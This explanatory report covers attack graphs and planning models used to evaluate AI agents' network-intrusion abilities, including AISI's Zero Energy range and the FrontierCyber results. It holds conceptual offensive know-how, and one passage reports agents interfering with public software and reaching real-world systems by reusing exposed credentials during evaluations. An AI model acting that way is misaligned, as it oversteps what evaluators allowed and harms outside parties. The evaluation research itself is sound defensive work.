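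These tasks show that people can extract a tree from a text fairly reliably. Analysts of a real network have to find the attacks themselves, so they could disagree much more, and neither study measured how much they do.

Software can now draw attack trees, but it introduces modelling choices of its own. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes AI agents that each receive a scan of a system and one threat, then produce a tree for that threat. Each step in these trees has a single parent, so an action that serves two subgoals has to appear twice, which can lead to double-counting. *ThreatForest* also treats every path from the top of a tree to a single leaf as a complete attack scenario, but a path that passes through an AND is only part of one. In the fictional network, such a path could give the attacker the credential but no way to use it, because the file server is on another branch.

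## How is an attack graph generated?

Software generates an attack graph from a description of a network and a library of attacker actions. The main designs differ in what they record while building the graph. Some become unmanageable at around ten machines, while others can handle a thousand.

### Collecting the facts

Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, describe a generator that researchers still use and extend. It needs to know a lot about a network:

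- the known flaws on each machine
- the services that run there, and with what permissions
- the connections that firewalls and routers allow between machines
- who has an account on which machine
- which data each person may use, so that the software can recognize a violation

A scanner on each machine reports that machine's flaws and settings, and a public database lists what each flaw lets an attacker do. In the 2005 version, administrators still had to enter the accounts and the locations of important data by hand.

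The connections between machines are particularly hard to get right. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) points out that a firewall can have thousands of rules, many of which apply only to certain machines. A scan from one machine tests only a few of these rules, so a generator that relies on scans can miss connections and every route that depends on them. To avoid this, the generator has to read the configuration files of the firewalls and routers.

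### Describing the actions

The generator also needs the preconditions and effects of each attacker action. The table for the fictional network lists seven actions, but nobody has to write seven separate descriptions. If the outside world counts as a machine that the attacker controls from the start, three general rules are enough:

1. An attacker who controls machine A can gain control of machine B if A can connect to B and B has a flaw that allows a remote takeover.
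2. An attacker who controls machine A can gain a credential if it is possible to find that credential from A.
3. An attacker who holds *f* and *c* can gain *d*.

The software fills in A and B with every pair of machines that fits the facts. Rule 1 then produces the actions for the two break-ins from outside and the two attacks on the file server. Rule 2 produces the two searches for the credential, and rule 3 produces the login. The rules don't include the chances of success, so the analyst has to add them separately.

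MulVAL's rules are general in the same way, so a newly discovered flaw usually requires a new fact but no new rule. The original rules could handle 84 per cent of the Red Hat Linux flaws in the catalogue Ou and colleagues used. They didn't cover flaws that only leak or alter data, because the public database didn't record which data an attacker could read or change.

Analysts also have to decide how much detail to include. Lippmann and Ingols cite an estimate that working out the preconditions and effects of a single flaw takes between 10 minutes and 2 hours. More detail can also make the results less accurate. One tool they review modelled the individual programs an attacker might use to copy files onto a machine. Its results indicated that deleting one of these programs would block the attack, but the attacker would have had several other ways to copy the files. Lippmann and Ingols suggest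 assuming the worst, that anyone who controls a machine can bring in whatever tools they need. This is much less work, but the graph may include some steps that a real attacker could not carry out.

### Recording whole states

Sheyner and colleagues (2002) generated attack graphs with a model checker, a program that checks whether a design can ever reach a forbidden state. As in Swiler and Phillips's design, each node is a complete state of the attack, which here includes the connections and trust between machines and whether an alarm has gone off. The team gave the model checker a statement such as "the attacker never gains full control of the database machine without setting off an alarm". A standard model checker would have produced one attack that made this statement false. The team modified theirs to produce all such attacks and to leave out any state from which the attacker could no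 longer reach the goal. Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprint the team's paper in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*.

Their first example had two target machines and four kinds of attack. Each state consisted of 91 yes-or-no values, which allow 2⁹¹ combinations, but the attacker could reach only 101 of them, and the tool finished in about 5 seconds. The team then added two machines, four more kinds of attack, some further flaws and more flexible firewall settings, which raised the number of reachable states to 6,190. Leaving out states that could not lead to the goal removed only 242 of these, so the finished graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. It took 2 hours to build, of which model checking took only 5 minutes and the team's own code for writing out the graph took the rest. Better programming could have saved much of that time, but it could not have stopped the number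 of states from growing.

The fictional network shows where this growth comes from. An attacker who has broken into neither entry machine has no privileges, which is one state. Otherwise the attacker holds *w*, *s* or both. Each of these three possibilities can occur with any of five combinations of the other privileges: none, only *f*, only *c*, both *f* and *c*, or all of *f*, *c* and *d*. This gives 1 + 3 × 5 = 16 reachable states, although the network has only 5 privileges and 7 actions.

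If the network gains more staff computers with the same routes to *f* and *c* as the first, each one adds only one privilege and three actions. But it roughly doubles the number of states, because in nearly every existing state the attacker may or may not also hold the new machine. With *k* staff computers there are 5 × 2ᵏ − 4 states.

| Entry machines | Whole states | Privileges | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
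| 2 | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 156 | 8 | 16 |
| 12 | 20,476 | 15 | 37 |
| 22 | 20,971,516 | 25 | 67 |

Most of these states differ only in which interchangeable machines the attacker controls. Lippmann and Ingols therefore suggest treating machines with the same flaws and connections as one. This would bring the network in the last row back to its original size, but it helps less when the machines differ.

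Whole states do have the advantage of representing changes that a list of privileges leaves out. In the paper that Longstaff and Wing reprint, the team gave each kind of attack a chance of setting off an alarm, then calculated that an attacker had at best a 0.2 chance of reaching the database machine undetected. Monitoring the connection between the two target machines cut this to 0.025, while monitoring only the database machine cut it to 0.16. The team chose the detection chances arbitrarily, so the figures illustrate the method and are not estimates for a real network.

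### Recording each privilege once

Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik (2002) avoided listing states by assuming monotonicity, which means that an attacker never loses a privilege once they gain it. The assumption fails for some attacks, such as one that crashes a service the attacker needs later. Where it holds, an action stays possible once it becomes possible, so the order in which the attacker gained earlier privileges doesn't matter. The software only has to work out whether the attacker can ever gain each privilege, and by which actions.

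The software can do this in rounds. In the fictional network, an attacker who starts with nothing can gain *w* and *s*, so the software marks both in the first round. In the second round it marks *f* and *c*, which the attacker can gain from either machine, and in the third it marks *d*. The fourth round adds nothing, so the process stops. Every round before the last marks at least one new privilege, so the number of rounds is at most the number of privileges plus one. The finished graph contains 5 privileges and 7 actions, and it still includes every route to the database.

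The work in Ammann and colleagues' algorithm grows as a power of the network's size instead of exponentially, but a high power can still be impractical. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) estimated that the limit Ammann and colleagues proved could amount to N⁶ for a network of N machines, so doubling the network could multiply the work by 64. They called this estimate very conservative and could find no measurements on large networks to compare it with. Ammann and colleagues had demonstrated the algorithm by hand on three machines. Lippmann and Ingols considered it the best in the research literature at the time, but only for networks of up to a few hundred machines.

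### Deriving the graph with logical rules

MulVAL deduces its conclusions from facts and rules written in Datalog, a simple logical language. A standard reasoning program applies the rules until they produce no new conclusions. The 2005 version could show individual attack routes but not a complete graph. In 2006, Ou and colleagues changed it to record every successful use of a rule, and they built the graph from that record.

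The resulting graph has two kinds of node. One represents a fact, such as "the attacker controls *f*", and is an OR of the rule uses that could make the fact true. The other represents a single use of a rule and is an AND of the rule's preconditions. The graph is therefore a kind of attack tree with shared actions, and exact costs are just as hard to calculate.

Ou and colleagues proved that MulVAL needs at most on the order of N² deduction steps for a network of N machines. The most demanding rule involves two machines, one the attacker already controls and one that the first can connect to. Each can be any of the N machines, so there are at most N × N pairs to consider. The graph's size has the same limit.

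They then measured the running time on simulated networks of up to 1,000 machines. In the hardest case, where every machine could connect to every other, the number of deduction steps did grow as N², but the time grew somewhat faster, between N² and N³, because looking up stored facts took longer as the tables filled. The largest networks nearly exhausted the test computer's one gigabyte of memory, a small amount today. Sparser networks were easier. When every connection ran through one central machine, the graph stayed the same size however many machines they added, because only one route led to the target.

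For comparison, Ou and colleagues ran Sheyner's tool on a network of 10 machines with 5 flaws each. It took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges. The tool ran on a slower computer than MulVAL did, so the times are not directly comparable, but its running time grew exponentially.

A compact graph can contain a huge number of routes. With two entry machines, the fictional network has four combinations of a source for *f* and a source for *c*. With twelve, it has 144, and further layers of machines would multiply that number. The earlier version of MulVAL, when it listed routes one by one, had this problem on a real network of only 20 machines. An evaluator can therefore generate the graph of a large practice network but be unable to list every route an AI agent might take.

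Generated graphs can also contain loops, which don't mean the same thing as loops in real intrusions. Suppose the web server were the only way into the fictional network, and an attacker who held *f* could use it to break into *w*. The graph would have an edge from *w* to *f* and another back to *w*. The edge back is useless, because nobody can hold *f* without already having held *w*. But if *w* and *s* are both open to the outside and can be used to attack each other, both edges matter, since the attacker might break into either machine first. Ou and colleagues show that a standard method for removing loops can delete real routes. They describe a safer method, which removes an edge only if the attacker would always need the privilege it leads to before getting the one it starts from, but they had not yet built it into their software.

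### Graphs of accounts and permissions

The attack graphs that security teams use most are probably those of BloodHound and similar tools, which deal mainly with permissions rather than software flaws. BloodHound maps Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organization's accounts and computers. The graph's nodes are users, groups and machines. An edge might mean that a user belongs to a group, that a group has administrator rights on a machine, or that a user is logged in to a machine, so an attacker who controls the machine could take over that user's account.

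Such a graph is relatively easy to generate because the directory already contains most of the facts, and a small set of rules covers what each permission allows. An analyst can then search for the shortest path from an ordinary user's account to one that controls the whole organization. Defenders also look for choke points, which are nodes that many paths go through, because removing one permission there can block many paths at once. A path can exist even if every machine has the latest security patches. At Equifax, for example, the attackers needed only stolen passwords to reach further databases.

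A shortest-path search treats each edge as sufficient by itself, so it can't directly represent an action with two preconditions. If the login to *d* appeared as one edge from *f* and another from *c*, the search would wrongly treat either one as enough. The software has to check such combinations in advance and add a single edge when all the conditions hold. The graph also goes out of date as people log in and out, so a path that existed when the software collected its data may be gone an hour later.

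### Graphs built by language models

The older generators depend on people to write rules and convert information into a form the software can read. Much of what is known about attacks exists only as prose, and in 2026 several teams used language models to turn that prose into graphs.

In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to produce whole attack graphs for cars. Their system gives a model a description of a car's internal network and material retrieved from a collection of 12,786 known flaws and 140 documents about past security incidents. They ran eight models ten times each on four published attacks, against a Jeep, a Mercedes-Benz, a Nissan and a BMW, for a total of 320 runs. For each test, they removed the documents about that attack and hid the make of the car.

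Each graph received two scores, one for feasibility and one for knowledge. The feasibility score gives no credit for a broken step or any step after it. Up to 60 points depend on the share of steps that are valid before the first break, so a four-step attack with a mistake in step two earns 15 of those 60. The remaining points depend mainly on whether each step leads sensibly to the next, with penalties for impossibilities. The knowledge score gives credit for each correct step, regardless of what comes before it.

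The three proprietary models averaged 59.0 out of 100 for feasibility, and the five open-weight models averaged 39.2. GPT-5.2 scored 83.9 on the BMW, the highest result in the study, but only 40.6 on the Jeep. In nine of ten attempts at the Jeep, it assumed a common type of connection where the car used a different one, and under the strict rule this early mistake cancelled most of what followed.

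The rule makes sense for a chain, where each step depends on the one before, but it can be too harsh for a graph. Suppose a model describes the attack on the fictional network as *s*, *c*, *f*, *d* and gets only *c*, the search for the credential, wrong. The rule also cancels *f*, the attack on the file server, which needs only *s* and would still work. If scoring followed the graph's edges, only *c* and *d* would be cancelled, and the model would earn 30 of the 60 points instead of 15.

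Pi and colleagues also measured how often the models got each stage of an attack at least partly right. The rate was 95 per cent for getting into the car's systems and almost 99 per cent for the final effect on the vehicle, but only 15 per cent for execution, the stage in which the attacker's code runs. Entry points and effects are similar from car to car, whereas execution often depends on software specific to one model of car. An expert has to take that software apart or test the actual vehicle to find the details. At least one element was invented in 76.9 per cent of the graphs, such as a flaw or a communication protocol that does not exist.

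It's unclear how far the scores reflect reasoning about an unfamiliar car. When the team gave the models no retrieved material, the average feasibility score was 47.8, compared with 46.6 for the full system. The collection made no measurable difference to the score, although it let people trace steps back to documents. The four attacks are also well known, and a model could have recognized one from the car's design even without its name. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones tested, so the scores may understate what is possible now.

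*Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (Stevanovic and Wachter, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role. Ordinary scanners find the facts, and fixed programs translate them for MulVAL. Language models help write the rules in advance, and people check those rules. MulVAL does all the reasoning, so a model cannot invent a step while the graph is being built. On 54 web-security puzzles from the Cybench collection, the system took a median of 24.9 seconds per puzzle, including 2.7 seconds for MulVAL's reasoning.

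All 54 graphs contained a route to the goal, but in 24, no route included any of the flaws needed for the known solution, and only 28 graphs included all of those flaws. On average, 83.9 per cent of the routes in a graph were unrelated to them. Some of these routes may be real alternatives that the puzzle's designers did not intend, though the study did not test them. Others may exist only because a rule is too permissive. MulVAL guarantees that its conclusions follow from the rules and facts, but it doesn't check whether those are true. Stevanovic and Wachter conclude that the graphs are not yet reliable enough to guide an agent without further checks.

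A third approach builds the graph from what an agent has already done. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, mostly from the security company Alias Robotics, had language models turn the logs of AI agents testing a system's security into graphs, partly to help the agents themselves. They compared the graphs from five exercises with graphs made by two outside professionals. The models' graphs had 6 to 15 nodes, matched 70 to 90 per cent of the professionals' nodes, and were produced 60 to 245 times faster.

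A graph can have the right nodes but the wrong routes. For example, a graph of the fictional network could include all five privileges but omit the edge from *w* to *f*, which the attacker needs if the attack from *s* fails. The graphs were also small, and larger ones would have more connections for the models to get wrong.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also use fixed rules to repair the models' output. The rules exclude loops, remove endings that involve no vulnerability, and join any disconnected starting point to the main one. These repairs suit their purpose of calculating the best strategies for an attacker and a defender, but would harm a study of how agents change path, because they delete dead ends and returns and can add a connection the agent never used. A graph made from a log also includes only what the agent noticed, whereas MulVAL includes every route that follows from its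 facts and rules.

Evaluators who build their own practice networks can avoid some of these problems. They choose the machines, accounts and firewall settings, so they can take the facts from their configuration files instead of relying on a scanner or a language model to find them. A language model can suggest rules, and a program such as MulVAL can derive the graph. The evaluators can then test each step on the actual machines, which is practical for a graph with a few dozen actions even if it contains thousands of routes.

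## What if the attacker finds a route that is not in the graph?

Evaluators can find steps that don't work by testing each step of an attack graph on the actual machines, but this won't reveal working steps that are missing from the graph. Attack graphs normally depend on the closed-world assumption, which treats any step not in the model as impossible and so can make a network look safer than it is. Most also assume monotonicity, meaning that attackers keep every privilege they gain, which usually makes the attacker look stronger.

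### Steps nobody listed

An analyst who relies on MulVAL treats any privilege it can't derive as out of reach. In the fictional network, the defender could remove every route to the database from the graph by deleting the credential from the staff computer *s* and taking the web server *w* offline. But if an administrator had saved a backup copy of the database on *s* and forgotten about it, an attacker who broke into *s* could read the copy without the file server or the credential. The real chance of success would then be 0.5, even with both defences in place. Without the backup, an attacker who tried every action against the undefended network would have a chance of only about 0.30.

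The forgotten backup is a misconfiguration, and a more thorough search of the network might have found it. An unknown software flaw is harder to find because no public database lists it, so an ordinary scanner cannot check for it.

### Privileges that do not last

Monotonicity lets software generate large graphs quickly, but attackers do lose privileges. Suppose an attacker holds both *w* and *s* and can attack the file server *f* from each, with a 0.5 chance of success per attempt. If the two attempts are independent, the chance of getting *f* is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If a failed attempt permanently crashes the file server, the attacker gets only one attempt and the chance falls to 0.5.

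Defenders can take privileges away too. An administrator who changes the database password makes the stolen credential *c* useless. A security team that disconnects the staff computer evicts the attacker from *s*, but the attacker still has any password copied from it. A realistic model therefore has to specify which privileges disappear together.

An attacker can lose access even when nobody is defending. Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested existing AI agents on a 46-machine practice network belonging to the Singapore Armed Forces. OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, broke into a server in all three of its runs, but its connections there failed eight times in total. Each time, it repeated the break-in and went straight back to exploring, whereas a skilled human tester would normally have set up a more stable connection first. A monotone graph would show one successful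 break-in per run and none of the lost connections.

In such a graph, no action can leave the attacker worse off. An evaluator who uses it to judge an agent's choices cannot penalize an attack that crashes a service the agent needs later. Graphs of whole states can represent these losses, but they grow much faster.

### Counting the flaws an attacker would need

In 2010, Wang, Jajodia and colleagues first proposed a partial answer to the problem of unknown flaws, and they present it in *k-Zero Day Safety* (2013). A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no patch exists. Nobody can list such flaws in advance, but an analyst can ask for *k*, the smallest number of different zero-days an attacker would need to reach a particular target. A larger *k* suggests a safer network, because one attacker is less likely to have several unknown flaws that all work on the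 same network at the same time (Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues, *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*).

In the fictional network, *k* is 0, because an attacker can reach the database without using any unknown flaws. Suppose the defender patches every known flaw in *w*, *s* and *f* but leaves the credential where it is. The attacker now needs one unknown flaw to enter *w* or *s* and another to take over *f*, so *k* is 2. If the staff computer and the file server run the same software, a single flaw might open both, and *k* would be 1.

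An analyst calculating *k* therefore has to track flaws that serve more than one purpose, much like the shared actions in an attack tree. Albanese and colleagues note that calculating the exact value is intractable, meaning no known method is practical for large networks in general.

This measure relaxes the closed-world assumption for software flaws, since the analyst no longer needs to know what they are. It still requires a complete attack graph, with the right connections, accounts and locations of data. If a forgotten backup of the database is on *s*, the attacker needs one unknown flaw instead of two. If *s* also has an easily guessed password, the attacker needs none. An analyst who knows about neither mistake will still calculate a *k* of 2.

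The measure also depends on unknown flaws being hard to find. Suppose an attacker needs to find three, and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding another. If the chance of finding each is 0.1, the chance of finding all three is 0.001. If AI raises the chance for each to 0.5, the chance of finding all three rises to 0.125, although *k* is still 3. In practice the chances are probably linked, because an agent that is good at finding one flaw is likely to be good at finding others.

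The metric *k* also does not help with monotonicity. It is the number of flaws an attacker needs, which stays the same if the attacker keeps losing access and has to use one of them again.

### A network with no planted route

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a cyber range called Zero Energy that is a good test of what agents can do without a listed route. AISI's earlier ranges, such as The Last Ones, each contained a weak route for agents to find. Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted route (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 1 December 2026).

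The range represents the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, the security company behind BloodHound, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the company's corporate, management and research systems are separate, and its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. Each agent started on a machine with network access but no login credentials for the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI gave it no other guidance.

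AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

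Both Astra models went beyond known techniques: they formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, tested these hypotheses with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. An evaluator whose graph came only from a library of known attacks could have missed some of these steps.

The test conditions limit how far the result applies to real attacks. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the success rates don't apply to the versions the public can use. The range also had automated protection but no security team, and it was small, with no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a smaller network has fewer ways in but is easier to navigate.

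The lack of a security team also made monotonicity more realistic than it would be in a company. Agents could still crash a service or lose a connection, but nobody was there to change passwords or evict them. In a median run, GPT-6 Astra had nearly two days to try things. The result is therefore strong evidence that agents can find unlisted routes, but it does not show much about how they cope when a defender closes a route they are using.

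AISI had also misconfigured the network, which let the models reach some internal systems that should have been unreachable from their starting point. The models effectively began with a foothold inside the company, though without credentials. This weakens the evidence that they could have broken in from outside, and AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version.

The mistake also illustrates why the closed-world assumption fails. Specialists had designed and reviewed the network over several months, yet it contained a connection they hadn't intended. An attack graph based on their design would have omitted that connection. A value of *k* based on the design could have been too high, because the models could skip machines they were supposed to break into first.

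The success counts don't show how varied the routes were. If every successful run used the same few unexpected steps, the designers could add those steps and have a fairly complete graph. If the routes differed widely, the graph may still be missing many others.

### Unplanned routes in real systems

AISI also looked for unplanned routes in its own cloud research platform. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes two weeks of testing on a separate copy of the platform. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a way to do this by chaining five steps, for less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the problem.

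The study also shows why evaluators shouldn't accept every new route a model proposes. AISI used three methods: a model read the platform's source code, an autonomous agent probed the running system, and a security researcher worked with a model interactively. Reading the code produced the most reports of serious problems, but many were less serious than the model had suggested or impossible to exploit, in some cases because another part of the code already prevented the attack. This method was the easiest to set up, but engineers spent so much time sorting through its reports that it became the most labour-intensive. The other two methods both found the misconfiguration behind the five-step route and showed that it worked.

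FrontierCyber, a set of tests from Irregular, focuses on whether an agent can find individual attack steps. Its 226 challenges use current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws or prescribed methods of attack. In some, an agent must discover a new flaw, while in others it can exploit a known one in a realistic setup. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 challenges (38 per cent), compared with 34 (15 per cent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included several zero-days, one of them in a widely used database system.

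| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Apart from the Elite challenges, which neither model solved, predicted difficulty was a poor guide to the results. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at the other three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Analysts who add chances of success to an attack graph have to make similar predictions. These results suggest that they could badly misjudge how hard an AI agent will find even the steps they have thought of.

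Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, yet the same model solved Zero Energy in every completed run. These results are compatible because a network has many machines and connections, and a mistake in one of them may be enough to let an attacker through, whereas an attacker targeting a single well-protected product has fewer options. The accidental head start in Zero Energy may also explain part of the difference.

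### Searching without a prepared list

The system that Tung and colleagues built, also called AEGIS, creates attack routes for exercises in which people practise defending a network. It doesn't need a prepared list of attacks. Instead, it builds its own graph in stages:

1. Scanning: it uses full administrative access to identify the software on each machine and the connections between machines.
2. Searching: language models look online for published flaws and working code that exploits them. They also propose attacks based on misconfigurations or on tricking users.
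3. Testing: an agent tries each attack on the actual machine. If it works, AEGIS adds it to the graph.
4. Finding a route: the system combines the working attacks into routes and carries them out, trying alternatives when a step fails.

To prove that an attack worked, the agent has to create a file in a specified place on the target machine. AEGIS then checks for the file through its administrative access, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's report.

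The testing stage addresses a weakness that Tung and colleagues saw in Cochise, another agent they tried. Cochise rejected a potentially usable attack without testing it because the software's version number didn't match. An agent can therefore make its own closed-world assumption and miss a route that is open to it.

In the exercise network, AEGIS found complete routes through three or four machines. It also found open ports, default passwords and overly permissive firewall rules that the network's designers had not intended.

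AEGIS can still miss routes, because it relies mainly on published attacks for software flaws and isn't designed to discover new ones. It also can't plan some attacks that abuse the normal workings of a network's login system. One of the two attack scenarios that human experts wrote for the same exercise used only techniques of this kind and no catalogued software flaws, so a graph from AEGIS would have left that route out.

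Tung and colleagues also keep monotonicity. In their model, a successful attack adds access to one or more machines, and a failed attack changes nothing. AEGIS has a routine for stabilizing new connections, which makes losing one less likely, but its graph cannot represent such a loss.

### When the answer key is incomplete

Many tests of AI agents depend on a ground-truth graph, the designers' record of possible steps and routes. If the record is incomplete, a strong agent can get a poor score. Suppose a test of the fictional network gives one point for breaking into either entry machine and one each for *f*, *c* and the database's contents. An agent that breaks into the staff computer and finds the forgotten backup achieves the goal but earns only two points. Another agent that gets *s*, *c* and *f* but runs out of time before logging in earns three. A grader who compares each action with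 the graph might also mark the first agent's search for backups as a mistake.

Evaluators can account for routes outside the graph by checking only whether the agent reached the goal. In Zero Energy, the agent had to recover a piece of secret data from the research systems and could take any route. FrontierCyber also uses objectives that evaluators can verify without knowing the method in advance.

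But an agent free to look for any route may find one that leads out of the test. AISI disclosed in August 2026 that agents in one of its cyber tests had interfered with public software projects, though CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying that it had deliberately allowed internet access and that the agents had not escaped. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. AISI kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy tests.

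A missing edge in a ground-truth graph can be ambiguous. The designers may have tried the step and found that it doesn't work, they may never have thought of it, or they may have ruled it out because it would affect systems outside the test. A grader needs to know which, because an agent that tries an impossible step has wasted some effort, while one that finds an overlooked step deserves credit. A forbidden step should count as a violation even if it works, and the designers should block it technically instead of just leaving it out of the graph.

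### Adding what agents discover

Evaluators can improve an incomplete graph by adding new steps after each run. They look through the agent's log for privileges it gained in a way the graph doesn't include. They then repeat the step on a fresh copy of the network, because the reports from AISI's cloud study show that a model's description alone is not enough. A direct check like the one in AEGIS can confirm that the agent gained the privilege.

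The evaluators also have to find out what the step requires. Suppose an agent that controls both *s* and *f* discovers a second copy of the credential on *f*. The agent may have needed only *f*, or it may also have needed something from *s*. The evaluators can check by repeating the search from a fresh start with access to *f* alone. If they skip this check, the new edge could make some routes look easier or harder than they are. They should also record anything the step destroys, such as a service that crashes, although a monotone graph cannot represent this.

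A new edge can change what earlier results mean. An agent that took the shortest known route may have missed a much shorter one, and a supposed dead end may not be one. To compare agents fairly, evaluators need to keep the logs of earlier runs and rescore them with the updated graph. They could fix the misconfiguration instead, but then later agents would be taking a different test.

The updated graph will also reflect the abilities of the agents tested so far, so it is risky to conclude that it is complete because several runs in a row add nothing new. In Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol found no successful route in any run, but both newer models found one in every run they completed. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it might have concluded that no successful route existed.

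## How does an attacker plan with full or partial knowledge of the network?

An attack graph shows which steps are possible but not which one to take next. Planning models provide a way to choose the next step, and they differ mainly in how much knowledge of the network they give the attacker. Penetration tests, in which specialists attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, also differ in this way. In the usual terms, as given in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), a white-box test provides complete information about the system, a black-box test provides none, and a grey-box test provides some.

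### Planning with a complete map

Classical planning is the white-box case. The planner has a complete description of the start state, and actions always work as described, so a plan is a fixed sequence of actions. In the fictional network, one plan is to break into *s*, look for *c* there, attack *f* from *s* and log in.

The same plan through *w* also takes four actions, so a planner that only counts actions ranks the two equally, although their chances of success are 0.20 and 0.06. The modeller can fix this by giving each action a cost equal to the negative logarithm of its chance of success. Adding costs is then equivalent to multiplying chances, so the plan with the lowest total cost is the one most likely to work from start to finish.

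*Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning* (Boddy, Gohde and colleagues, 2005) used a planner to find attacks by insiders, who already have legitimate access to a system. Its model of a small office included people, doors and keys as well as computers. The model had 56 kinds of action, and a typical problem started with 200 to 300 facts. The planner usually found a plan of 20 to 50 steps in less than a second. In one 29-step plan, an employee captures an administrator's password as it crosses the office network, uses it to change the permissions on a secret document, and reads the document. An analyst could ask for the plan with the lowest risk of detection, or block one attack and see whether the planner found another.

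The number of actions was a problem even in this small office. One kind of action, relaying a document between computers, had nine blanks for the planner to fill in. With three candidates for each blank, that makes 3⁹ = 19,683 possible actions. The team split it into two actions with five and six blanks, which reduced the total to 3⁵ + 3⁶ = 972. Experts who reviewed the model still thought a realistic one would need to be about ten times larger, with plans twice as long.

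In *Attack Planning in the Real World* (2013, first presented in 2010), Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte connected a planner to Core Impact, a commercial penetration-testing tool. Their software translated the tool's nearly 300 remote exploits into about 1,800 planning actions, because each exploit needs a separate action for every operating system it works on. It also converted the information the tool had gathered about the network into a start state. The planner produced a plan, and the tool carried it out on the target machines.

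The team measured how planning time grew, mostly on simulated networks:

| What they increased | Size reached | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in the network | 480 | A plan in 25 seconds |
| Machines to pass through on the way | 20 | A plan of over 60 steps, with no increase in memory |
| Available actions | 1,440, up from 720 | 124% or 163% more time, depending on the planner |
| Machines the attacker must control | 100 out of 200 | A plan in under 6 seconds |

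The experiments varied one quantity at a time, so the attack on the 480-machine network had to pass through only one other machine. Planning is fast because the planner looks for a single route and doesn't build the whole attack graph. As a result, it doesn't show the alternative routes.

These problems were easier than they look, because every exploit in the Core Impact model requires control of one machine and gives control of another (Hoffmann 2015, *Simulated Penetration Testing*). With a single target, the best plan is therefore the shortest path through the network. This would not be true of the fictional network, where the login needs both *f* and *c*.

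Recent papers still use classical planning. *CVE2AP* (2026) has language models write attack paths in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, and *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) combines a planner with AI agents.

### When actions can fail

Lucangeli Obes and colleagues acknowledge that even well-tested exploits sometimes fail. A classical plan has no instructions for handling a failed exploit, so the attacker has to stop or run the planner again.

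A Markov decision process, or MDP, gives a probability for each outcome of each action. The attacker sees the outcome before choosing again, so the solution is a policy, which gives an action for each state, instead of a fixed sequence of actions. In the fictional network, for example, if the attack on *f* from *s* failed, the policy would send the attacker back to try through *w*. *An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios* (Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes, 2013) took a step towards such models by giving each exploit its own probability of success.

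One of the two weaknesses Hoffmann identifies in this approach is that it treats repeated attempts at an exploit as independent. If an exploit has a 0.3 chance of success, ten attempts raise the chance to 97 per cent. But a real exploit usually fails because the target doesn't have the right flaw, so further attempts will fail too. Hoffmann's remedy is to allow each exploit only once per target, which is also the rule in the fictional network.

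The other weakness is harder to fix. An MDP of this kind treats attempts as independent, so the attacker learns nothing from one failure about what else might fail. But two exploits often depend on the same setting, so when one fails, the other is more likely to fail too.

### When part of the network is hidden

Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2012), in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, put the uncertainty in the state of the network instead of in the actions. An exploit either works on a given machine or does not, but the attacker doesn't know exactly what software the machine has. This is partial observability, and the model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It uses three ideas:

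- An observation is what the attacker learns from an action, such as the result of a scan or the failure of an exploit.
- A belief state is the probability the attacker gives to each possible state of the network.
- A policy now gives the next action for each belief state, because the attacker can't see the true state.

After an observation, the attacker updates the belief state with Bayes' rule. If the action itself has changed nothing, the rule is:

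new belief in a state = old belief in that state × chance of the observation in that state ÷ overall chance of the observation

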